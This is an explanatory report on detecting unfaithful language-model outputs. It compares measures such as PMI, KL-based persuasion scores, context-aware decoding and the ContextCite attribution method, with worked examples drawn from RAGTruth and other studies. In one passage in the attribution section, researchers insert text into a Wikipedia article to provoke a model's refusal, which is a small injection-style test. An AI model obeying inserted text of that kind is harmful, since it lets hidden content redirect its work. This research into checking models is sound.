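# Input reliance versus prior reliance as a runtime signal of an unfaithful language model

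## What does it mean for an output to rely on its input or on the model's prior?

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing. Its output can come from the text it receives for a task or from what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. People often want the answer to come from the text they supply, such as a contract to summarize or the current manual for a piece of software. Sometimes it comes from training instead, in equally fluent prose, and the reader has no easy way to tell. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure, while a model runs, how much its output depends on each source, hoping to catch outputs that ignore the supplied text.

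A model can write outdated code even when its prompt describes the update. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed the function scipy.histogram from its main namespace. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the notice of that change into a prompt, with its advice to call numpy.histogram directly, and asked for code that followed it. They did the same for 270 changes in eight libraries, with 11 models whose training data ended before the changes. When the prompt held only the short notice, about 25% of outputs ignored it completely. Adding the official documentation cut that to about 7%. Not every such failure came from memory, since some outputs invented functions that never existed. But of the 195 outputs that still ignored the update under the most careful prompt, 16.4% used only the old function.

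Those were small or older models, but a newer one has shown the same behaviour. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and forgot to turn on its search tool. The model's training data ended in 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he showed it news articles from 2025, but it kept giving the year as 2024 and called the articles fake.

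### Context, prior and conflict

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The context is everything the model receives for a task, including instructions, documents, tool results and earlier conversation. The prior is what the model would say from training alone, without the part of the context in question. Researchers call the stored facts behind the prior parametric knowledge. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which parametric knowledge favours the token "Tokyo", but the context is about "Paris 2024" and favours "Paris".

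Input reliance is how much an output depends on a given part of the context, and prior reliance is how much it depends on what the model learned in training. Input reliance varies from one part of the context to another. For example, a summary may depend heavily on the article but hardly at all on the instruction to keep it under a hundred words.

The distinction matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Developers adopt RAG largely because the knowledge stored in a model's parameters goes out of date, so an answer from the prior defeats the purpose.

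A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for creating one. The experimenter first asks the model a question by itself and records the answer, which counts as the model's parametric knowledge on that question. The experimenter then adds a passage incompatible with that answer and asks again. The new answer may match the first answer, the passage, or neither. The procedure does not show which source is right.

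How often a model follows a passage over its trained answer depends heavily on the set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Older studies had seemed to contradict each other. One from 2021 found that models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time, while one from 2024 found that they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages, because the 2021 study swapped names inside existing text, which left clues that something was wrong, while the 2024 study used fluent text written for the purpose.

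When a model's input conflicts with its prior, its response usually doesn't mention the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models documents that argued for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using only questions that every model answered correctly without the document. Most responses adopted the document's answer, except on a benchmark of overtly counterfactual passages, and only about a third flagged the conflict. An operator therefore usually needs another way to find out which source an answer came from.

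### The parts of a transformer

Some of the proposed measurements use the model's internals, so understanding them requires some knowledge of its architecture. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. This running sum is called the residual stream.

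Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add to the vector the model keeps at each token position. An attention head weights the earlier tokens and brings information to the current position, mostly from those with the highest weights. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) single out the copying heads, which mostly reproduce what they attend to and so carry a document's wording into an answer. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It behaves somewhat like a lookup table, in which patterns in the incoming vector act as keys and each match adds a stored value. Much of a model's factual knowledge appears to be stored in these layers.

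Attention and the feed-forward layers correspond only approximately to the context and the prior, respectively, though detectors such as ReDeEP start from roughly that division. Some attention heads mainly help to recall trained facts, and feed-forward layers also transform what the heads have just fetched from the document.

The logit lens gives a view of the process partway through. After the last layer, the model normalizes its vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding matrix W, to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token; a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step early. For the vector x after layer l,

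LogitLens(xₗ) = LayerNorm(xₗ) · W

and softmax then yields the distribution over words that the model would have produced had it stopped at layer l. One might find "Paris" in the lead at layer 20 and "Tokyo" at layer 28, which would suggest that the layers in between brought in the prior. The early readings are rough, because training fits W to the vectors that leave the last layer. They also require white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's internal activations and not only its text, and customers of a closed commercial model do not have it.

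### Faithful output, true output, faithful attribution

An output is faithful if the supplied evidence supports it or if it follows the supplied instructions, whether or not it is true of the world. Much of the literature, including Zhang and colleagues, calls an unfaithful output a "faithfulness hallucination" and an error about the world a "factuality hallucination". An output can be unfaithful without contradicting the evidence. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for instance, a sentence counted as unfaithful whether annotators marked it as contradicted by the documents or as not mentioned in them.

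An output can be faithful to its input and still be false. One of Jeripity Venkata's prompts names David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. A model that answers "David Nutter" follows its input, as it should in a RAG system, but misinforms the reader.

An output can also be true and unfaithful. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model responses with human labels, annotators marked claims that the source did not contain even when they might well be correct, such as the statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. These possibly true claims make up 13.5% of all the unsupported passages they marked, and about 29% of those in question answering. Niu and colleagues count them as faults because models often get such details wrong and because RAG prompts usually forbid facts from outside the documents, though some users would welcome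 the extra information.

Faithful attribution means that an explanation of the output correctly reports which parts of the context changed what the model wrote. Suppose a model correctly states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and cites an encyclopedia page from its context that supports the statement. If the model would have written the same words without the page, the citation misreports where the answer came from. Internal measurements can also mislead. Bae and colleagues found that the emphasis in attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each word, did not always match the source that the answer had followed.

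An output can be correctly attributed to its input and still be unfaithful to it. One passage in RAGTruth recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The numbers almost certainly came from the passage, so attributing them to it would be correct, but the answer contradicts the passage.

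### The hypothesis

Reliance monitoring is based on the idea that when the context is relevant and sufficient, high prior reliance combined with low input reliance makes an unfaithful output more likely. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) states this idea formally. The condition matters because if the search returned a page on the wrong subject, it is sensible for the model to rely little on it. Because the claim is about probability, single counterexamples do not refute it, but a large number of them would make it unsuitable as a basis for monitoring. There are two kinds of possible counterexample.

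| | The context supports the output | The context does not support the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output relied on the context** | The model reported the passage correctly | The model used the passage and got it wrong |
| **The output did not rely on the context** | The prior happened to agree with the passage | The model answered from its prior, against or beyond the passage |

A reliance score measures whether an output relied on its input, which is the row of this table, but the user wants to know whether the output is faithful, which is the column. The score is a proxy for faithfulness only to the extent that outputs fall in the top left and bottom right cells. If the model misreads a passage, the output still relies on the input, so it scores as well grounded and the error is missed. The score also raises a false alarm when the model answers from memory and the answer agrees with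 the document.

Misreadings may not be rare. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 RAGTruth cases in which a fresh annotation differed from the original, with 3,540 newly marked errors. It classifies only 8% of these errors as interference from prior knowledge, the category that plainly fits the hypothesis. Another 25% were mistakes of number or logic. In one, the source reported 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The largest group, 39%, consisted of generalizations that went further than the source. The original annotators had missed all these errors, so they are probably subtler than most. The categories also describe how an error looks, not what caused it, so an overgeneralization could come partly from the prior too.

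Answers that come from memory but agree with the document should be most common when the facts are well known. Bae and colleagues tested Llama 3 models that answered mostly from parametric knowledge when asked for the capitals of countries, even when the prompt contradicted it. The models mostly followed the prompt when asked about Olympic medallists, a less familiar subject. When the document is correct, a model that answers from memory in this way gives the right answer while relying little on the document.

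### What a usable signal has to do

Most studies grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful output a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing yields 0.5, and perfect separation yields 1.0. For example, if two unfaithful outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the detector correctly orders five of the six pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful output, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

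The number describes a ranking. It doesn't set the threshold for flagging an output or account for how common unfaithful outputs are. For example, a detector might catch 80% of unfaithful outputs and wrongly flag 20% of faithful ones. In RAGTruth, 66% of responses from the small model Mistral-7B contain an unsupported claim, so about 89% of the detector's flags on those responses would be correct. For GPT-4, 14% of responses contain one, so only about 39% of the flags would be correct.

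A runtime signal has two further requirements. It must work without a reference answer, since an operator who had the right answer would not need the model's. It must also arrive before a person or another program acts on the output. A chatbot can hold back a finished reply for a second while a check runs. If the output is a command that deletes a file, the check has to finish before the command runs.

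### RAGTruth

Most of these detectors are tested on RAGTruth. For 2,965 inputs, Niu and colleagues collected one response from each of six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2), for a total of 17,790 responses. The inputs are everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, news articles to summarize, and structured records of local businesses to turn into prose. Two annotators read each response independently and marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, grading each as evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked stretches, and a third reviewer examined the larger disagreements. At least one stretch was marked in 43.1% of responses. The rate was 68.6% for the business descriptions and about 30% for the other tasks.

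Some of that gap comes from a labelling rule. When a field in a business record was empty, models often wrote that the restaurant lacked the feature, and the annotators marked this as baseless. The rule accounts for 59% of the stretches of text marked in GPT-4's output for that task. An operator might reasonably not care about these errors, but a detector's AUROC still depends on catching them.

The set is still used because few others have such detailed labels. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only known public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test detectors token by token. The models that produced its responses are now three years old, and researchers who want responses from newer models generally have to label them by machine. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from three later models, labeled by a fourth, Qwen2.5-32B, whose most common mistake was to flag text that was fine.

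The original labels are in dispute too. Of the 1,546 cases that changed on re-annotation, 676 had no mark before. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three language models judged 176 answers that RAGTruth lists as clean, and called 74%, 78% and 98% of them unsupported. Such high rejection rates, and the spread between them, make these judgments weak evidence against the human annotators. But the re-annotation also suggests that the original labels missed unsupported answers, and Yeh and colleagues traced most of the 40 mistakes they reviewed from their own detector on RAGTruth to wrong labels or poor source documents. A perfect detector would therefore score below 1.0 on this set, though nobody has established by how much.

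## How does changing the input reveal what the output depends on?

The most direct way to measure input reliance is to remove the context and see what changes. An operator could ask the model the same question without the document and compare the two answers. But this shows only whether the answers differ, and they can differ by chance because the software often picks tokens at random. A finer test keeps the answer fixed and runs the model over it twice, once with the context and once without, recording the probability of each token. If the answer is far more probable with the context, it depended on the context. This is a counterfactual test because it compares the input the model received with one it never received. It requires token probabilities but not white-box access.

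### Emitted words and whole distributions

Let x be the question, c the context, and y the output, made of tokens y₁ to y_T. Write hₜ for the tokens that come before yₜ. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the context and the output is

PMI(y; c | x) = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | c, x, hₜ) − log p(yₜ | x, hₜ)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Zero means the context did not change how likely those words were. A negative value means the model wrote them even though the context made them less likely.

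The score is a sum over tokens, so it can also show which words depended on the context. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) used this quantity to find words in translated text whose likelihood rises sharply once a translation model has the surrounding context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens to compare sentences of different lengths.

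Scores for single tokens can understate how much the answer depends on the context, because the run without the context still includes the earlier part of the answer. Suppose a document names a "Dr. Marchetti" and the model splits the name into "March" and "etti". The document may raise the log-probability of the first token by several nats but that of the second by almost nothing, since "Dr. March" already makes "etti" fairly likely. In a long answer, the opening sentences can reveal much of what the document contained, so the later sentences appear less dependent on it than they were.

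PMI covers only the words that the model wrote. The alternative is to compare the two whole distributions over the vocabulary, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At step t,

Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v | c, x, hₜ) · log [p(v | c, x, hₜ) / p(v | x, hₜ)]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is the average of the tokens' individual PMI scores, weighted by how probable each token is with the context. It is never negative and has no upper limit, and exchanging the two distributions changes its value. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the last two problems. It measures the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint and averages the two results, so it is symmetric and cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

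### One example in four cases

Suppose a shop uses a RAG assistant, and a customer asks how many years a warranty lasts. From training alone, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.90 and "three" a probability of 0.01. The table shows what happens with different documents. In the last row, the customer instead asks whether the warranty covers water damage.

| Case | Answer written | Probability without the document | Probability with it | PMI (nats) | Supported by the document? |
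|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The document gives two years | "two" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| (b) The document gives three years, and the model follows it | "three" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 4.25 | Yes |
| (c) The document gives three years, and the model ignores it | "two" | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 | No |
| (d) The document does not mention water damage | "no" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

PMI works well on (b) and (c). In (b) the answer became 70 times as likely, an increase that almost certainly came from the document. In (c) the score is negative, because the model wrote an answer that the document had made less likely.

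The scores for (a) and (d) are almost the same, although the answer in (a) is faithful and the answer in (d) is a guess. In (a), the document and the prior each suffice to produce the answer, so removing the document changes little. The score also has a ceiling because no probability can exceed 1. An answer that starts at 0.90 can gain at most log(1/0.90), or about 0.11 nats, however much the model relies on the document. A monitor could divide each score by its ceiling, which would give about 0.5 for (a) and still 0 for (d). But for facts the model is nearly certain of without the document, the score and its ceiling are both tiny, so small fluctuations would dominate the result.

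The KL divergence has a different problem, which shows up in (c). Suppose that "three" rises from 0.01 to 0.35 there, and that all other answers together fall from 0.09 to 0.05. The divergence is then

0.60 · log(0.60/0.90) + 0.35 · log(0.35/0.01) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.09) ≈ 0.97 nats

The document moved the model a long way, but not far enough to change the answer. A monitor that reads a high divergence as good grounding would pass this output. (Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.38 nats, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.12, so a threshold chosen for one measure is useless for another.)

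On these four outputs, PMI ranks both unfaithful answers below both faithful ones, for an AUROC of 1.0, though the margin is only 0.05 nats. The divergence is roughly 0.02 nats for (a) and higher for (c), so it correctly orders three of the four pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers, for an AUROC of 0.75. PMI is therefore the more natural choice for judging a particular output. The divergence describes how strongly a context affects a model, whichever answer the model gives.

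### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, built two scores on the divergence. The persuasion score ψ belongs to a context c and a question q, and measures how far the context shifts the distribution of the answer A:

ψ(c, q) = KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) )

The susceptibility score χ belongs to the question alone. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

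χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

A question's susceptibility is its average persuasion score across contexts. If half of all contexts have a score of 2 nats and the other half have 0, the susceptibility is 1 nat. This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It ranges from zero, when no context affects the answer, to the full uncertainty of the answer, when the context determines it.

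To test the scores, Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of" and "official language of", from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 fake ones. They wrote 600 short contexts per relation, split equally among plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), assertive statements (with "definitely") and negations. They then asked open-ended and yes-or-no questions of six models from Pythia, an open model family released in 2023. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

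The relevance of the context had the most consistent effect. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than those that did not for 95% to 100% of relations with open questions and 83% to 100% with yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Assertive wording raised persuasion mainly for yes-or-no questions. Negation changed the scores for most relations, raising some and lowering others.

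Susceptibility was lower for entities that had probably appeared in the model's training data. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. The gap generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern was clearer in the highest scores, because rare pairs ranged from low to high while very common pairs stayed low.

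If the same document shifts a model's answers less on a famous subject than on an obscure one, a monitor that uses one threshold for all questions will probably flag too many answers about famous subjects. It could in principle use susceptibility to set a threshold for each question, but estimating susceptibility takes many extra runs with different contexts.

There is weaker evidence that persuasion scores track what a model does. Du and colleagues compared contexts that changed the model's answer to the one they supported with contexts that left its original answer unchanged. The successful contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores in only 59% of relations for open questions, and in 34% for yes-or-no questions. This may be partly because they computed the scores from the distribution of the next token alone instead of the whole answer. If the prior favours "New York" and the context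 favours "New Delhi", the difference doesn't show up in the score because both answers begin with "New".

Part of it is the problem in case (c). Du and Ryan Cotterell, a co-author of the original paper, later made this criticism of the score. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that a KL divergence gives the size of a shift but not its direction. Their targeted persuasion score measures how much closer a context brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, it is the change in that answer's probability, which for "three" in case (c) is 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34. They tested the score with Qwen-2.5 7B on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. Scores were generally higher when the model adopted the false answer. But, as in case (c), some contexts scored high even though the model did not give their answer.

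The targeted score can also detect effects that don't change the written answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative one, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The negative review shifted the score most when it came first or last, but the models' written ratings did not show this pattern. A drawback of using the score as a runtime signal is that someone must name the target answer in advance. The score also requires a finite list of possible answers, so it does not apply directly to a summary or a report.

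Unlike most deployed models, Pythia models have not been trained to follow instructions. That training appears to make models rely somewhat less on the context. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), models without instruction tuning followed a contradictory context about as often as their tuned versions or more often, with Qwen3-8B as the main exception. Liu and Chu placed a false sentence about the subject before each factual question, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo's country. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4%, and that of its instruction-tuned version from 79.2% to 55.3%. The size of the effect in a current system is hard to predict from these results, because these models are small and the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests followed a false sentence almost every time.

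### What to put in the context's place

Every counterfactual score depends on the baseline, which is the input used to represent "without the context". The three common choices are to delete the document, replace it with a random one, or change only the relevant detail. They can give very different scores for the same output.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives a small example of why deleting information measures only the effect of losing it, while replacing it also measures the effect of the new information. A classifier must choose between two labels and depends entirely on one piece of information. If that information is deleted, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original, certain output is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it is replaced with the information that belongs to the other label, the classifier gives the wrong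 label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

**Deletion** is simple and most closely matches the definition of the prior as what the model would say without the context. But deleting a document removes both its evidence and its cues about the subject, the style and the kind of answer the user expects. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia's primary language in front, "Spanish" became the top continuation. The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, yet a comparison with deletion would count it as support for the answer.

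**A random document** of the same kind cancels much of this effect, because both runs then contain a passage in the expected style. The LUMINA detector makes a similar comparison. But a random document is not neutral either. Niu, Yuan and colleagues found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the context, which they called contextual entrainment. This happened even when the context was a single random word such as "Promotion". The probabilities of such words started out tiny but could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, or 2.3 to 4.6 nats. That increase is as large as the score in case (b), even though the context contains no evidence.

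Entrainment distorts the comparison in two ways. If the random document contains a word of the answer, the baseline probability of that word goes up and the answer appears to depend less on the real document. The random document can also change what the model would have said from memory. When Liu and Chu put a true but irrelevant sentence before factual questions, average accuracy across six models fell from 74.1% to 55.9%. Such a baseline therefore doesn't quite measure the prior. Averaging over many random documents would reduce the influence of any one of them but would require more runs. Du and colleagues' formal definition obtains the "no context" distribution in this way, by averaging over contexts.

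**A minimally edited document** keeps everything except the fact in question. In case (a), the experimenter would change "two years" to "five years" and score the answer "two" again. If its probability drops from 0.95 to, say, 0.20, a difference of 1.56 nats, the model evidently follows the document. If the probability barely moves, the prior decided the answer. Deletion cannot distinguish these two possibilities. But editing does not work for case (d), because the document does not mention water damage and so has nothing to change. A person or another model also has to find the right words and edit them consistently, since a leftover clue that contradicts the new figure may lead the model back to its trained answer.

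The same choices arise when an experimenter removes one passage at a time in order to score single passages.

### Why removing text can mislead

Removing text may leave an input unlike anything in the model's training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". The model's response then reflects both the missing word and the broken sentence. Similarly, if a prompt says "answer from the passage below" but the passage has been removed, the model may reply that the passage is missing. The original answer would then have a very low probability in the baseline run, even if the model learned it in training.

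The test still shows that the change in input caused the change in output, because the model is fixed and only its input changed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they question what the result means. The model was never trained on such an input, so its response depends heavily on accidents, such as the random initialization of its parameters. A reader of the score, however, expects it to reflect what the model learned about the evidence.

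Their experiments with two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, show how much the method of removal matters. They removed the same words in five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. On one task, BERT lost up to 10 percentage points more when they replaced the words with zeros than when they used its built-in mask token. After they trained the models on inputs with missing words, the differences between methods almost vanished, which suggests that the models' unfamiliarity with such inputs had caused most of them.

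*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how unfamiliar altered text is to a generative model, Gemma-2b. It counted a film-review sentence as abnormal if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, replacing between 10% and 50% of the words with placeholder tokens made at least 93% of the sentences abnormal. Erasing the words made 20% to 81% abnormal, depending on how the words were chosen. When a second model filled the gaps with fluent text, 1% to 11% were abnormal. For a version of Gemma-2b trained only for the film-review classification task, almost none of the altered sentences were abnormal. These figures concern scattered words in short sentences. Removing a whole document usually leaves grammatical text, so the effect there is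 probably smaller, but this report has no comparable measurement to show how much smaller.

The resulting errors can be systematic. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly detects a brain tumour but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour remains visible. They call this skew missingness bias, and they also studied it in Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. To correct it, they fit a simple linear adjustment to the model's output scores without changing the model itself. This suits a multiple-choice exam better than free text, because the adjustment can overfit when the number of possible outputs is as large as a model's vocabulary.

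### Steering generation with the same difference

The comparison between the two runs can also change what a model writes. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model with and without the context at every step and multiplies each token's probability by a power of the ratio between the two runs:

new probability of v ∝ p(v | c, x, hₜ) · [p(v | c, x, hₜ) / p(v | x, hₜ)]^α

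The logarithm of the ratio is the token's PMI, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. In case (c) with α = 1, "two" gets a weight of 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 and "three" gets 0.35 × 35 = 12.25. After rescaling, "three" has a probability of about 97%. Shi and colleagues tested the method on a dataset that pairs questions with documents in which a random name replaces the correct one. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment.

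A fixed α also disturbs outputs when the two distributions hardly conflict. *AdaCAD* (2024) therefore sets α at each step to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, so the adjustment shrinks as they agree more. According to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), a later method called CoCoA combines three signals: another divergence, the change in the model's uncertainty when the context is added, and how clearly the context favours one token. None of these adjustments can fix case (d). If the document changes no probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every token, and the model makes the same unsupported guess as before.

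## Which passages did the output use, and how far can the answer be trusted?

Removing the whole document shows whether an answer depended on it. But a RAG system usually supplies many passages, and a person checking the answer needs to know which ones to read. Context attribution scores each passage, sentence or word by its influence on a given output.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish contributive attribution, which is finding the text that caused the output, from corroborative attribution, which is finding text that supports the output, whether or not the model used it. When a model misreads a passage, no text supports the output, so a corroborative method may find nothing, but a contributive method should still point to the misread passage. The methods below are contributive.

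### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn while keeping the output fixed. The score of passage i is the log-probability that the output loses:

sᵢ = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | c without i, x)

This is the PMI between the passage and the output, given everything else in the context. Suppose the shop's assistant receives ten passages and only one gives the warranty as three years. That passage would score 4.25 nats, the same as the single document in the earlier example, while a passage about delivery times would score almost zero.

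Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each passage, which can mean hundreds of runs if the passages are sentences. The Wikipedia articles in one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872.

It also measures the effect of each passage only while all the others are present. If two passages both give the warranty as three years, removing either leaves the other in place, so both score close to zero. Other answers need two passages together. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from one text in which Alice is taller than Bob and another in which Bob is taller than Charlie. Removing either text leaves the conclusion unsupported, so each receives credit for the whole effect.

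### Removing random subsets

ContextCite removes many passages at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability 1/2. A list v records the choice, with vᵢ = 1 for a source that stays and 0 for one that goes.
3. Run the model over the original output with each reduced context, and record the probability p(v) of that output.
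4. Convert each probability to log-odds, g(v) = log[p(v) / (1 − p(v))]. Log-odds can take any value, so they suit a linear fit better than probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model, g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, and use the weights w as the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that chooses b and w to minimize

(1/2n) Σⱼ [g(vʲ) − b − w·vʲ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where j runs over the n subsets and λ is 0.01. The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so most sources end up with a score of exactly zero.

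Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as there are sentences. LASSO can work with fewer if only a few sentences matter, which seems to be usual. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the output's probability by a factor of two or more. Of the statements Llama-3-8B wrote, 95% had at most 11 relevant sentences when it summarized news articles and at most 6 when it answered questions. The required number of runs grows roughly as k·log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32, 64, 128 and 256 runs and found that 32 were enough for useful scores. In one example, they used 32 runs to score the sentences of a 98-sentence article about the climate of Antarctica. Two sentences scored 58.1 and 33.9, and the next scored 3.06.

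Each weight estimates the average effect of adding a source, taken over random choices of which other sources are present. This average differs from the leave-one-out score when passages overlap or depend on each other. The table shows what an ideal fit would give for two passages, A and B, if the full context raises the probability of "three" from 0.01 to 0.70, a gain of 5.4 in log-odds. It also shows the scores from using each passage alone as context. All scores are in log-odds.

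| | Leave-one-out | Each passage alone | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A gives the warranty | A 5.4, B 0 | A 5.4, B 0 | A 5.4, B 0 |
| A and B both give it | 0 each | 5.4 each | 2.7 each |
| The answer needs A and B together | 5.4 each | 0 each | 2.7 each |

ContextCite finds the right passages in all three rows, and each of the other two methods misses them in one. But ContextCite gives two passages the same scores whether they state the same fact or are both needed for a conclusion, so a user can't tell from the scores whether the answer would stay the same without one of them.

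Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two other weaknesses. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence depends on the context, but the second follows from the first. Because the first sentence stays in place during the test, ContextCite may find no source for the second. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. If a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

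The method can still uncover causes that a reader would probably miss. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text designed to provoke a refusal into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to summarize it. The method gave its highest score to a sentence from the original article, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the researchers found that the model refused even without the inserted text.

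### Two tests of an attribution

Researchers check the scores against further ablations because nobody knows in advance which passages changed an output. The **top-k drop** is how much the output's log-probability falls when researchers remove the k highest-scored passages together. A larger drop means that the method found more influential passages. For k = 1, leave-one-out is the best possible method by definition, because its top passage is the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

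The **linear datamodeling score** (LDS) tests all the scores together. The experimenter removes random sets of passages, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the passages that remain, and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose passages A, B and C score 5, 1 and 0. The predictions are 6 for keeping A and B, 5 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. If the actual probabilities are in the same order, the LDS is 1.

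On both tests, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Average attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

Individual examples vary widely around these averages. Across 16 random news summaries, the correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the actual effects of ablations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Across 16 random questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.96. In the example with the lowest correlation, the ablations moved the log-odds by only about 3, compared with roughly 15 or more in the others. An operator can detect such cases by holding back a few ablations from the fit and checking how well the scores predict their effects.

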